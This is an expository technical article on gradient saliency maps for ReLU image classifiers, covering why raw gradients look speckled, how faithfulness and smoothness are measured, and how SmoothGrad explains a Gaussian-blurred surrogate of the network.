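# Faithfulness and smoothness in gradient saliency maps for ReLU networks

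## Saliency maps, ReLU networks, and what smooth and faithful mean

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of an input image by its effect on a machine learning model's output. Researchers use these maps mainly with image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a label such as "goldfish" or "cow" to a photograph. The map is usually a post-hoc explanation, meaning that researchers compute it after training, without changing the network. The simplest kind consists of the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels. This map looks grainy for the networks most common in computer vision, and a family of later methods makes it easier to read. In effect, these methods explain a smoother function in place of the network, so a clear map may not show how the network itself behaves.

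### The class score and the input gradient

A classifier with a thousand labels computes a thousand class scores for each image, where S_c is the score for label c. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where the sum runs over all labels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the score rather than the probability because a label's probability also rises when other labels' scores fall. For example, if a classifier has only two labels and both score 2, each has probability 0.5. If one score drops to 0, the other label's probability rises to 0.88, although its score is still 2.

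Their argument for the gradient starts from a linear classifier, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the x's are pixel values and the size of each weight w indicates how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) approximates it near a given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of S_c at the image. Together, these derivatives form the input gradient, also called the raw gradient or VanillaGrad. One run of backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes derivatives during training, produces all of them.

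For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 derivatives, three for each pixel, but the saliency map needs a single number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of every derivative and kept the largest across the three colour channels, so a pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets the value 0.7. This discards the sign, which shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the score. Other work keeps the sign. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the name saliency for both versions.

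### ReLU networks are linear in pieces

Each unit of a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink, which makes it piecewise linear. Chaining piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function, so every feed-forward network made of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear in its input, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out.

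A network with two pixels and two hidden units is enough to see the consequences. Let the pixel values x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), S = 3h₁ − 2h₂.

The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ divide the square of possible inputs into four regions, and S is a linear function on each one.

| Active units | Score S | Gradient (pixel 1, pixel 2) |
|---|---|---|
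| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ + 5x₂ − 3 | (1, 5) |
| h₁ only | 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 | (3, 3) |
| h₂ only | −2x₁ + 2x₂ | (−2, 2) |
| neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

At the input (0.60, 0.59), both units are active. The score is 0.55 and the gradient is (1, 5), so the second pixel looks five times as important as the first. Raising the second pixel by 0.02, to 0.61, moves the input across the line x₁ = x₂ and switches h₂ off. The score rises only to 0.63, but the gradient changes to (3, 3), so the two pixels now look equally important. The score is continuous over the whole square, while the gradient is constant inside each region and jumps at the borders.

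Real networks have the same structure with many more borders. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines the border as the set of inputs at which the gradient is discontinuous. The paper proves that, in networks with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line through input space is proportional to the number of neurons, much lower than the exponential growth with depth that is possible in principle. In experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, this number stayed close to the neuron count throughout training. The average distance from an input to the nearest border was between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, or about 0.002 to 0.008 for a network of 192 neurons. These networks were small and fully connected, so the figures do not carry over directly to a large classifier of photographs, but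 they suggest that a typical input sits close to a border and that the jump in the two-pixel example is not unusual.

### Smooth, robust and faithful

A saliency map is smooth when neighbouring pixels have similar scores. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call the opposite of smoothness "complexity", and they treat simplicity as necessary for people to understand an explanation. For example, a bright patch over a dog's head is much easier to interpret than ten thousand scattered dots.

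Researchers often want robustness for similar reasons to smoothness, but it concerns how much the map changes between two nearly identical images, rather than between pixels within one map. A common formal version, Lipschitz stability, requires a constant L such that the map never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The two-pixel network has no such constant. Between the two inputs above, the gradient changes by 2.83 while the input changes by 0.02, a ratio of 141. If the two inputs are ten times closer together, still on either side of the line, the ratio is ten times larger. Sarpong and Commey give this failure of raw gradients as a main reason for methods that average them.

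*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies just as well to images. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model would not have needed the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation loses something by simplifying, so they would ask whether it is faithful enough for its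 purpose.

Deciding what a test should measure is harder. Jacovi and Goldberg identified assumptions behind existing tests, including that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. The raw gradient of the two-pixel network fails by that standard, because (0.60, 0.59) and (0.60, 0.61) have nearly the same score but quite different maps. Yet the gradient at each input is exactly the slope of the network's function there, so it is faithful in another sense. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions.

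Whether a saliency map is faithful depends partly on the perturbation scale, the size of the input change at which the explanation is meant to predict the network's response. At the earlier point (0.60, 0.59), the derivative for the second pixel is 5. If that pixel rises by 0.01, the derivative predicts the change in score exactly. If it rises by 0.4, the derivative predicts a gain of 2.0, but the true gain is 1.22, because the input leaves its region after the first 0.01 and the slope beyond the border is 3. Neither scale is correct in general, so a claim that a map is faithful means little unless it specifies the scale.

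A surrogate is the smoother function that a smoothing method explains in place of the network. Take the average of the gradients on the two sides of the border, (2, 4). A map that passes through this value changes less abruptly, but no input gives the two-pixel network a gradient of (2, 4). That gradient belongs to a different function, one with a rounded bend where the network has a kink. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, produces such blends systematically, while Grad-CAM draws a coarse map from a late layer of the network. In most methods the surrogate is implicit, and Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that nobody then knows its properties, including how well it would classify. They call the distance between its gradient and the network's the explanation gap. (Sarpong and Commey use "explanation surrogate" more narrowly, for a linear function of which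 features are present.)

### Two kinds of frequency

The Fourier transform puts numbers on smoothness by rewriting a signal as a sum of waves. Take a row of eight pixel scores from each of two saliency maps:

- Row A: 6, 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- Row B: 7, 5, 7, 5, 3, 1, 3, 1

Both rows are bright on the left and dark on the right, but row B also flickers from pixel to pixel. Multiplying a row by the wave with k cycles, entry by entry, and adding up the products measures how much of that wave the row contains. This sum is X_k = Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/8), with n running from 0 to 7, where the complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. The fastest wave that eight pixels can hold has four cycles and alternates between +1 and −1, starting with +1. For this wave, the sum is 7 − 5 + 7 − 5 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 8 for row B and 0 for row A. The power at frequency k is the squared size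 of X_k, and the powers at all frequencies make up the power spectrum. The table gives the powers as shares of the total, leaving out the row's mean and counting each frequency k together with its mirror image 8 − k.

| Cycles across the row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Row B | 68% | 0% | 12% | 20% |

The high-frequency end of the spectrum is called its tail, and the flicker makes row B's tail heavier than row A's. But row A, which has no flicker, still has 15 per cent of its power at three cycles because of the sharp edge in its middle. A filter that removes high frequencies blurs edges along with grain, whether or not the edges give the viewer true information. For a whole map, the transform runs over width and height, and Mehrpanah and colleagues average the result over directions to get a single curve.

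The frequency discussed so far is spatial frequency, which is how fast the scores vary from pixel to pixel. Research on neural networks also uses "frequency" in a second sense. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish image frequency, the rate of change across neighbouring pixels, from response frequency, the rate at which a network's output changes as the pixel values change. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) sorts research on convolutional networks into the same two groups. Function frequency is a plainer name for response frequency. A tiny change in the image can greatly change the output of a network with high function frequency.

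A saliency map can have high spatial frequency even when the function has low frequency. For example, a linear classifier of eight pixels with weights 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a saliency map that alternates at every pixel, which is the highest spatial frequency possible. But the classifier has the same slope everywhere, so its function frequency is the lowest possible.

The opposite case is a network that averages the eight pixels and feeds the mean into a sawtooth function with 1,024 teeth. Hanin and Rolnick cite a ReLU construction of such a function that needs only 34 neurons. Every pixel has the same derivative, so the map is flat, even though the output rises and falls a thousand times as the image goes from black to white. So a grainy map alone is not evidence of a jagged function. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the two tails are related in networks trained on data such as images,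 where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Many papers test faithfulness by changing the image and measuring how the classifier's output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such tests in *RISE* because the usual alternative, comparing a map with boxes that people had drawn around objects, measures agreement with people. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a correct map highlights the road, but would be marked wrong when compared with the box around the car.

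The deletion test ranks the pixels by their saliency, sets the top few to a constant value such as zero, and records the probability of the class. It repeats this with the next few pixels until none are left. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is good, because removing pixels that matter should make the probability drop quickly. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of saliency, so a large area under the curve is good.

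Suppose two maps of one image, P and Q, give these probabilities:

| Fraction of pixels changed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map P | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Deletion, map Q | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Insertion, map P | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.32 and 0.61 under the two deletion curves. Map P does better because it has the smaller area, and its insertion score is 0.68. Both deletion curves start from the full image and end at the empty one, differing only in the order in which pixels are removed. Two maps that rank the pixels identically therefore get identical scores, even if the maps look different. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the usual reading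 that high insertion with low deletion means a faithful explanation. On photographs from the ImageNet collection, Petsiuk and colleagues reported deletion scores from 0.11 to 0.14 and insertion scores from 0.66 to 0.73 for four methods applied to ResNet50, a standard classifier.

The choice of what replaces missing pixels also matters. For insertion, they started from a blurred image because restoring a patch on a plain canvas adds new edges, and a classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. For deletion, they used constant values because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

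### What smoothing can remove

Suppose we smooth the map of the linear classifier with weights 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on by averaging each pixel's score with its neighbour's. Every pixel now scores 0.5, including the four with weight 0, so smoothing has removed a true and complete description of what the classifier does. In the two-pixel network, smoothing across the border replaces the gradient (1, 5) with (2, 4). If the second pixel rises by 0.4, the smoothed gradient predicts a gain of 1.6, which is closer to the true gain of 1.22 than the raw gradient's 2.0. Here smoothing removed a detail that mattered only for very small changes. The smoothed maps alone don't show which kind of loss occurred, so judging a smoothing method requires finding out what it removed and whether the network was using it.

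## Why the raw gradient of a ReLU network looks noisy

The brightest pixels in a raw gradient map of a photograph are usually on or near the object, but they are scattered, with dark pixels between them. The rough location is still useful. Simonyan and colleagues took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30 per cent as samples of the background, then used a colour segmentation program to outline the object. This method had an error of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. However, their network had been trained only on image labels, not object positions. Each of their published maps was the average of ten maps from cropped and mirrored copies of the image, so it was not entirely raw.

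### Differentiation amplifies fast variation

Suppose that a class score depends on a single pixel value x between 0 and 1:

S(x) = x + 0.001 sin(2π · 1000x).

The score climbs steadily from 0 to 1, with a ripple of a thousand cycles that never moves it by more than 0.001. A plot of the score would look like a straight line. The derivative is

S′(x) = 1 + 2π cos(2π · 1000x),

which swings between −5.3 and 7.3 a thousand times. It is negative for about 45 per cent of pixel values, even though brightening the pixel by any visible amount raises the score.

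The derivative of a wave A sin(2πωx) is 2πωA cos(2πωx), which has the same frequency ω but 2πω times the amplitude. Since the Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves, differentiation multiplies the amplitude of each component by 2πω and its power by (2πω)². If one wave has 100 times the frequency of another but 1 per cent of its amplitude, their derivatives have the same amplitude.

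Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, derived this result for explanation methods and described the gradient as a high-pass filter, which strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones. They gave this as one reason why raw gradient maps look scattered. Their analysis uses function frequencies, not spatial ones.

### The spectrum of a kink

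The amplification matters only if the network's function contains high frequencies, and the kink in each ReLU supplies some. The slope of a ReLU steps from 0 to 1 at the kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except for an infinitely narrow spike there. This spike contains all frequencies in equal amounts. Integrating the spike twice gives the ReLU, and each integration divides the spectrum by the frequency k = 2πω. The spectrum of a ReLU therefore falls as 1/k².

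Softplus, ln(1 + exp(βx))/β, is a rounded version of the ReLU that approaches it as β grows. Its slope is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose own slope is a smooth bump about 1/β wide instead of the ReLU's spike. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) also treats softplus as the integral of a sigmoid. The size of softplus's component at frequency k is the ReLU's 1/k² multiplied by (πk/β)/sinh(πk/β). This factor is close to 1 when k is far below β and shrinks exponentially when k is above β. The table gives the sizes of the components for β = 1.

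| Frequency k | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Softplus | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.006 | 0.0000002 |
| Slope of ReLU | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Slope of softplus | 1.4 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.0000009 |

At frequency k = 5, the ReLU's spectrum is about 200,000 times as large as softplus's. Differentiation multiplies the size of each spectrum by k. This makes the ReLU's tail much heavier, since it decays as 1/k instead of 1/k², but it makes little difference to softplus, whose tail still decays exponentially.

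Similar rules hold for whole networks. *SKI to go Faster* (2023) proves that the transform of a network's output decays faster than exponentially if the network uses GELU, a smooth activation function, whereas for a ReLU network the paper guarantees only that the squares of the components have a finite sum. (The networks in that paper take a frequency as their input and the transform is a signal in time, but the mathematics is the same in both directions.)

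Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that the spectrum of a ReLU network with d inputs depends strongly on direction. In almost all directions, the spectrum falls with frequency k as 1/k^(d+1), which is extremely fast for an image with thousands of pixel values. But in directions perpendicular to a border between linear regions, it can fall as slowly as 1/k², like the spectrum of a single ReLU.

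### From kinks to speckle

Those directions help explain how kinks in the function produce grain in the saliency map. In the two-pixel network of the previous section, the unit h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) has weights (1, −1), which are perpendicular to its border, the line x₁ = x₂. When the input crosses the border, the gradient changes from (1, 5) to (3, 3), a jump of (2, −2), which is a multiple of those weights. Similarly, when any first-layer unit switches on or off, the saliency map gains or loses a scaled copy of that unit's weight pattern. A filter that detects edges has positive weights next to negative ones, so adding or removing its pattern makes neighbouring pixels differ.

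Rahaman and colleagues write the gradient within one linear region as the product of all the network's weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units set to zero. Each pixel's derivative is therefore a sum over the paths from that pixel to the output whose units are all active. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window, make the gradient more uneven because it passes only through the position that held that value.

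A grainy map is still not inevitable. The earlier sawtooth network has a flat map, and training also works against high frequencies to some extent. Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with 5 to 50 cycles. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones had larger amplitudes, a preference they call spectral bias. This suggests that the high-frequency part of a trained network's function is often small, but even a small ripple can dominate the gradient if its frequency is high enough.

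### Shattered gradients

Deeper networks have more kinks and more paths. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects gradients, mainly to explain why very deep networks are hard to train. The effect is hard to see with inputs that have as many dimensions as photographs, so they began with networks that have a single number as input and a single number as output. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU units with random initial weights. They plotted the derivative of the output as a curve, using 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

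With one hidden layer, the curve looked like brown noise, the path of a random walk. This is because each unit switches on at its own threshold, and the derivative at x is the sum of the output weights of all units with thresholds below x. Moving x to the right adds one random weight at a time. Neighbouring inputs share most of their terms, so their derivatives are similar. The power of a random walk falls roughly as the square of the frequency, which agrees with the 1/k decay for the slope of a single ReLU.

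With 24 layers, the curve looked like white noise, a sequence in which each value is unrelated to the one before. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, so its spectrum has no decaying tail. Balduzzi and colleagues checked the resemblance with the autocorrelation function, which measures how similar the derivatives are at inputs a given distance apart. As they added layers, this function quickly came to match that of white noise.

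They also proved how fast the similarity disappears. Suppose half of the units in every layer are active for one input, half for another, and a quarter for both. A path contributes to the gradient only if all its units are active. Of the paths active at the first input, half are still active at the second after one layer, and a quarter after two. Different paths have unrelated random weights, so only the shared paths create a correlation between the two gradients. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

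Residual networks lose the correlation more slowly. Their skip connections add the input of a layer to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. For a simplified residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues derived a correlation of (3/4)^L, or 0.06 for ten layers. If the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. They predicted a correlation of 0.1 for such a network with 100 layers, and 0.7 if each layer's output is multiplied by 0.1 before the skip connection adds it to the input. In the experiment with a single input, the derivative curve of a 50-layer residual network was between brown and white noise.

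To see whether the same happens with real images, they built convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers and computed gradients for batches of 256 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In the two-layer networks, groups of images had visibly similar gradients. This structure soon disappeared as plain networks became deeper, but remained visible in a residual network with 50 layers.

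The theory applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The correlations are also between gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle is variation between pixels within one map. Shattering is therefore more direct evidence of poor robustness than of graininess. The experiments did not measure whether shattering contributes to speckle, but it may, because neighbouring pixels reach the output through partly different paths, and sums over disordered paths need not be similar.

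### Whether the speckle is noise

Backpropagation gives the same raw gradient map every time for the same network and image, and apart from rounding errors, every value is the exact derivative. The speckle in the map is therefore not noise in the usual sense of a random disturbance that changes between measurements. Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their work on the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness, argue that it reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information.

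"Reliance" is a strong word, because a function can contain fast variation that has no noticeable effect on its predictions. In the single-pixel example, the derivative at x = 0 is 7.3, which predicts that increasing x by 0.1 will raise the score by 0.73, but the true gain is 0.1. Image files commonly store 256 brightness levels, which are 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The example's ripple completes almost four cycles within that distance, so even the smallest edit to the file is too coarse to follow it. The derivative is correct for infinitesimal changes, but it poorly predicts the effect of any change that someone could make to the stored image.

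Rahaman and colleagues found that networks can learn ripples that don't help with the task. They trained a network to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, but added a wave, a multiple of sin(k‖x‖), to the label of each image x, where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the vector of pixel values. They then measured the error on separate images with clean labels. When the wave had a high frequency, the error fell as the network learned the labels, then rose as it learned the wave. A raw gradient from the end of training would include the slope of this wave at full strength. But because the researchers added the wave themselves, we can't tell from this experiment how much of an ordinary classifier's speckle has a similar origin.

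There is also evidence that some high-frequency information is useful. *GmNet* (2025) compares two versions of the image classifier ResNet18, one with the smooth activation GELU and one with ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6. The ReLU6 version was consistently better at learning from high-frequency components. If a classifier uses fine detail, an explanation with all fast variation removed will leave out some of what the classifier uses.

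### Changing the gradient without changing the prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a different objection, which concerns the class score itself. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But it changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

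Suppose a classifier takes two pixels as input and has two labels, with scores S_cat = 3x₁ and S_dog = x₂. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the probability of "cat" is 0.73. The gradient of the cat score is (3, 0), which suggests that only the first pixel matters. Adding 10x₂ to both scores changes them to 6.5 and 5.5 and leaves the probability at 0.73, but the gradient becomes (3, 10), so the second pixel looks more important. Subtracting 3x₁ from both of the original scores also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the cat score is then zero for every image and its gradient is (0, 0).

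Simonyan and colleagues had preferred scores to probabilities so that the other labels would not affect the map. The example shows the cost of that choice, since a score has no meaning for the prediction until the softmax compares it with the others. One way out is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability:

∇ log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ P_k ∇S_k.

The gradient of g now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two terms cancel because the probabilities add up to one. The result is (0.81, −0.27) in all three versions of the cat classifier.

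Srinivas and Fleuret showed that this does not solve the whole problem. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Adding ε sin(mx) to the loss changes it by at most ε, but changes the derivative for each pixel by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the derivatives by up to 10. Gradients of the loss are also close to zero when the network is very confident, so small random effects from training can dominate them.

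These constructions prove that a raw gradient map can be misleading, but they don't prove that the maps of ordinary networks are misleading. How serious the problem is depends on what a map should be faithful to. The versions of the cat classifier compute different scores, so a reader studying the internal computation might accept that their maps differ. But all the versions have the same preference between "cat" and "dog" on any given image, so the difference should not be acceptable in maps meant to explain that preference.

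Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why gradients look as meaningful as they do if training constrains them so little. They hypothesized that a network's scores happen to act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, with exp(S_c) proportional to the probability density of images in class c. The gradient would then point towards images that are more typical of the class. To test this, they trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with 100 labels. The networks used softplus with β = 10 because the training method needs second derivatives, which are zero inside each region of a ReLU network.

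One version had standard training and reached 78.0 per cent accuracy. A second had an extra training term, known as score matching, that pushed the implicit model closer to the real images, and it reached 72.2 per cent. A third had a term with the opposite effect and reached 74.9 per cent, and a fourth had a penalty on large gradients and reached 76.6 per cent. The maps from score matching and from the gradient penalty were visibly less noisy than those of the standard network.

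They then used the four networks' gradients to explain the standard network. For each set of maps, they replaced the pixels with the lowest saliency by the image's mean value and measured how well the standard network still classified the images. A good map should give low saliency to pixels the network can do without. On this test, the maps from the smoother networks, trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty, explained the standard network better than its own gradient did. The standard network's gradient may have done worse because it only describes the effect of small changes, and replacing many pixels at once is a large change.

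Srinivas and Fleuret advised practitioners not to use gradients of class scores to explain predictions. They also recommended that tests that remove pixels track probabilities or accuracy rather than scores. The deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues already do this.

### Whether large gradients mark the pixels that matter

Users of saliency maps commonly assume that pixels with large gradients matter more for the prediction than pixels with small ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Earlier results were mixed. In sanity checks, researchers scrambled a network or its training labels to see whether the maps changed. Raw gradients passed these checks, while several better-looking methods failed. But when researchers deleted the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, raw gradients did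 no better than a random ranking.

Shah and colleagues used DiffROAR, a variant of the retraining test. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients and made two new datasets. One kept only the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 10 per cent, and the other kept the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy on bottom-ranked pixels from the accuracy on top-ranked pixels. A positive difference means that pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label. Retraining is necessary because a network that has only seen complete images may fail on mostly black ones for reasons unrelated to the map.

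The results varied with the dataset. For small fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive. On images of clothing, gradients were mostly no better than random rankings. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the datasets kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

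DiffROAR has a weakness as a test of faithfulness, because the retrained networks may use information that the original network ignored. Shah and colleagues accepted that the test can't be conclusive without knowing which features a network uses, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset where this is known. Each image has two blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed, uninformative pattern of lines. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block. Networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on this task, and blacking out the uninformative block almost never changed their predictions.

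Even so, the raw gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps also marked places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they named feature leakage. When they trained networks on images that always had the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit, which is consistent with their hypothesis.

A simplified dataset shows the mechanism. Each input has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the label. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of those five and 0 for the rest. Shah and colleagues proved that an idealised, infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer also has an optimal solution whose gradients are equally large in every position where a signal could occur. A real network with 10,000 hidden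 units behaved the same way.

Suppose that the third number is 1. Setting it to zero removes all evidence for the label, while setting the first number to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. Yet raising the first number by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, as the gradient predicts. The gradient is therefore faithful to how the network would respond to a small change, but it doesn't show which parts of this input produced the prediction. This failure is different from speckle, since it occurs even though the function in the example is linear and has no high frequencies for a filter to remove.

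Shah and colleagues also examined networks trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The gradients of these networks passed DiffROAR on all four datasets and highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST. But adversarial training produces a different network, so its cleaner map does not explain the original network.

With their explanation gap, Mehrpanah and colleagues judge other methods against the raw gradient, which is risky. On BlockMNIST, for example, a map of a standard network that highlighted the digit and left the other block dark would score worse because of its distance from the raw gradient, even though the network's predictions hardly ever depend on the other block.

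## SmoothGrad: averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image

SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times, computes the raw gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the gradients into one saliency map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *SmoothGrad*. They suspected that speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate over distances too small to matter. To look for such fluctuations, they tracked one pixel's derivatives along a straight line from a photograph to a copy with very weak added noise (standard deviation 0.01). The derivatives changed considerably, even though a person could not tell the two ends of the line apart and the network classified every image along it correctly.

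Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that a local average of the gradient would be more meaningful than its value at one point. They accepted that the scattered bright pixels might be central to the network's decision.

### The algorithm and its settings

For an image x and a class score S, SmoothGrad computes

M(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇S(x + εᵢ),

where the sum runs over n noisy copies. Each εᵢ contains a separate random number for every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The method needs no change to the network, but it takes n runs of backpropagation instead of one.

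Smilkov and colleagues tried different settings on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They preferred a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, which is 26 to 51 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They displayed the absolute values of the averages because the sign of a derivative often depends on the scene. For example, brightening a ball may raise the score for "ball" if the ball is white on a dark background, but lower it if the ball is dark on a white background. They also capped the brightest 1 per cent of values, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map look black.

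Smilkov et al. evaluated SmoothGrad visually. They inspected 200 randomly chosen images and found its maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They reported no numerical test of faithfulness because they regarded the quantitative evaluation of maps as an unsolved problem. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the inspection showed that the maps were plausible.

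The straight-line experiment is also inconclusive, because its noise was at least ten times weaker than SmoothGrad's usual noise. Fluctuations over such a short distance may be harmless, but the usual noise level also removes slower variation in the gradient.

### The surrogate is a blurred network

SmoothGrad's surrogate has an exact definition. Let

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)],

where E is the average over all possible values of the noise. This function is the original network blurred by a Gaussian. The blur acts on the network's function, not on the picture: S_σ(x) is the average score of many grainy images, not the score of one soft-focus image. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of S_σ, and the proof takes only a few steps.

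Raise pixel i by a small amount t, and write eᵢ for the image that is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so

[S_σ(x + teᵢ) − S_σ(x)] / t = E{[S(x + ε + teᵢ) − S(x + ε)] / t}.

As t shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the derivative of the blurred network. The fraction inside the average on the right becomes the derivative of the original network at x + ε, unless that point lies on a border between linear regions. Borders have no volume and ε is Gaussian, so x + ε lands on one with probability zero.

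It remains to show that the limit of the average equals the average of the limits. The dominated convergence theorem guarantees this if the fractions never exceed some fixed bound. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions, so it has a steepest slope, and no fraction can be larger than that. Therefore

∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)].

The average over n copies has this expected value for every n, and converges to it as n grows. ∎

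The blurred network has no kinks, because S_σ(x) can be written as the integral of S(u) p(u − x) over all images u, where p is the Gaussian density. Here x appears only inside p, which is infinitely differentiable. For a single unit max(0, z), blurring turns the step in the slope into an S-shaped curve, much like the slope of softplus.

The two-pixel network from the first section shows how SmoothGrad affects robustness. Its raw gradient jumps from (1, 5) at the input (0.60, 0.59) to (3, 3) at (0.60, 0.61). With σ = 0.1, the exact gradients of the blurred network at these inputs are (1.67, 3.79) and (1.85, 3.74). The distance between the two maps falls from 2.83 to 0.18, but neither new map matches any of the original network's four gradients.

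SmoothGrad's surrogate, S_σ, is explicit, so anyone who runs the method can also estimate S_σ by averaging the class scores of the noisy copies. The network already computes these scores to get the gradients. If the highest average score belongs to a different label from the original prediction, the map describes a function that classifies the image differently from the network.

Such a disagreement is possible because the noisy copies are not very close to the original. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, noise with σ = 0.1 puts almost every copy at a distance of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, from the original. Changing every pixel value by exactly 0.1 would move the image equally far.

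Some noisy copies are not valid images. If a pixel is completely black, half of its noisy values are below the lowest possible brightness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the effect of such out-of-range samples "inherent noise" and reports that it makes up as much as 12.62 per cent of SmoothGrad's maps. The proof above still holds, but the blurred network then depends partly on scores for inputs that are not valid images.

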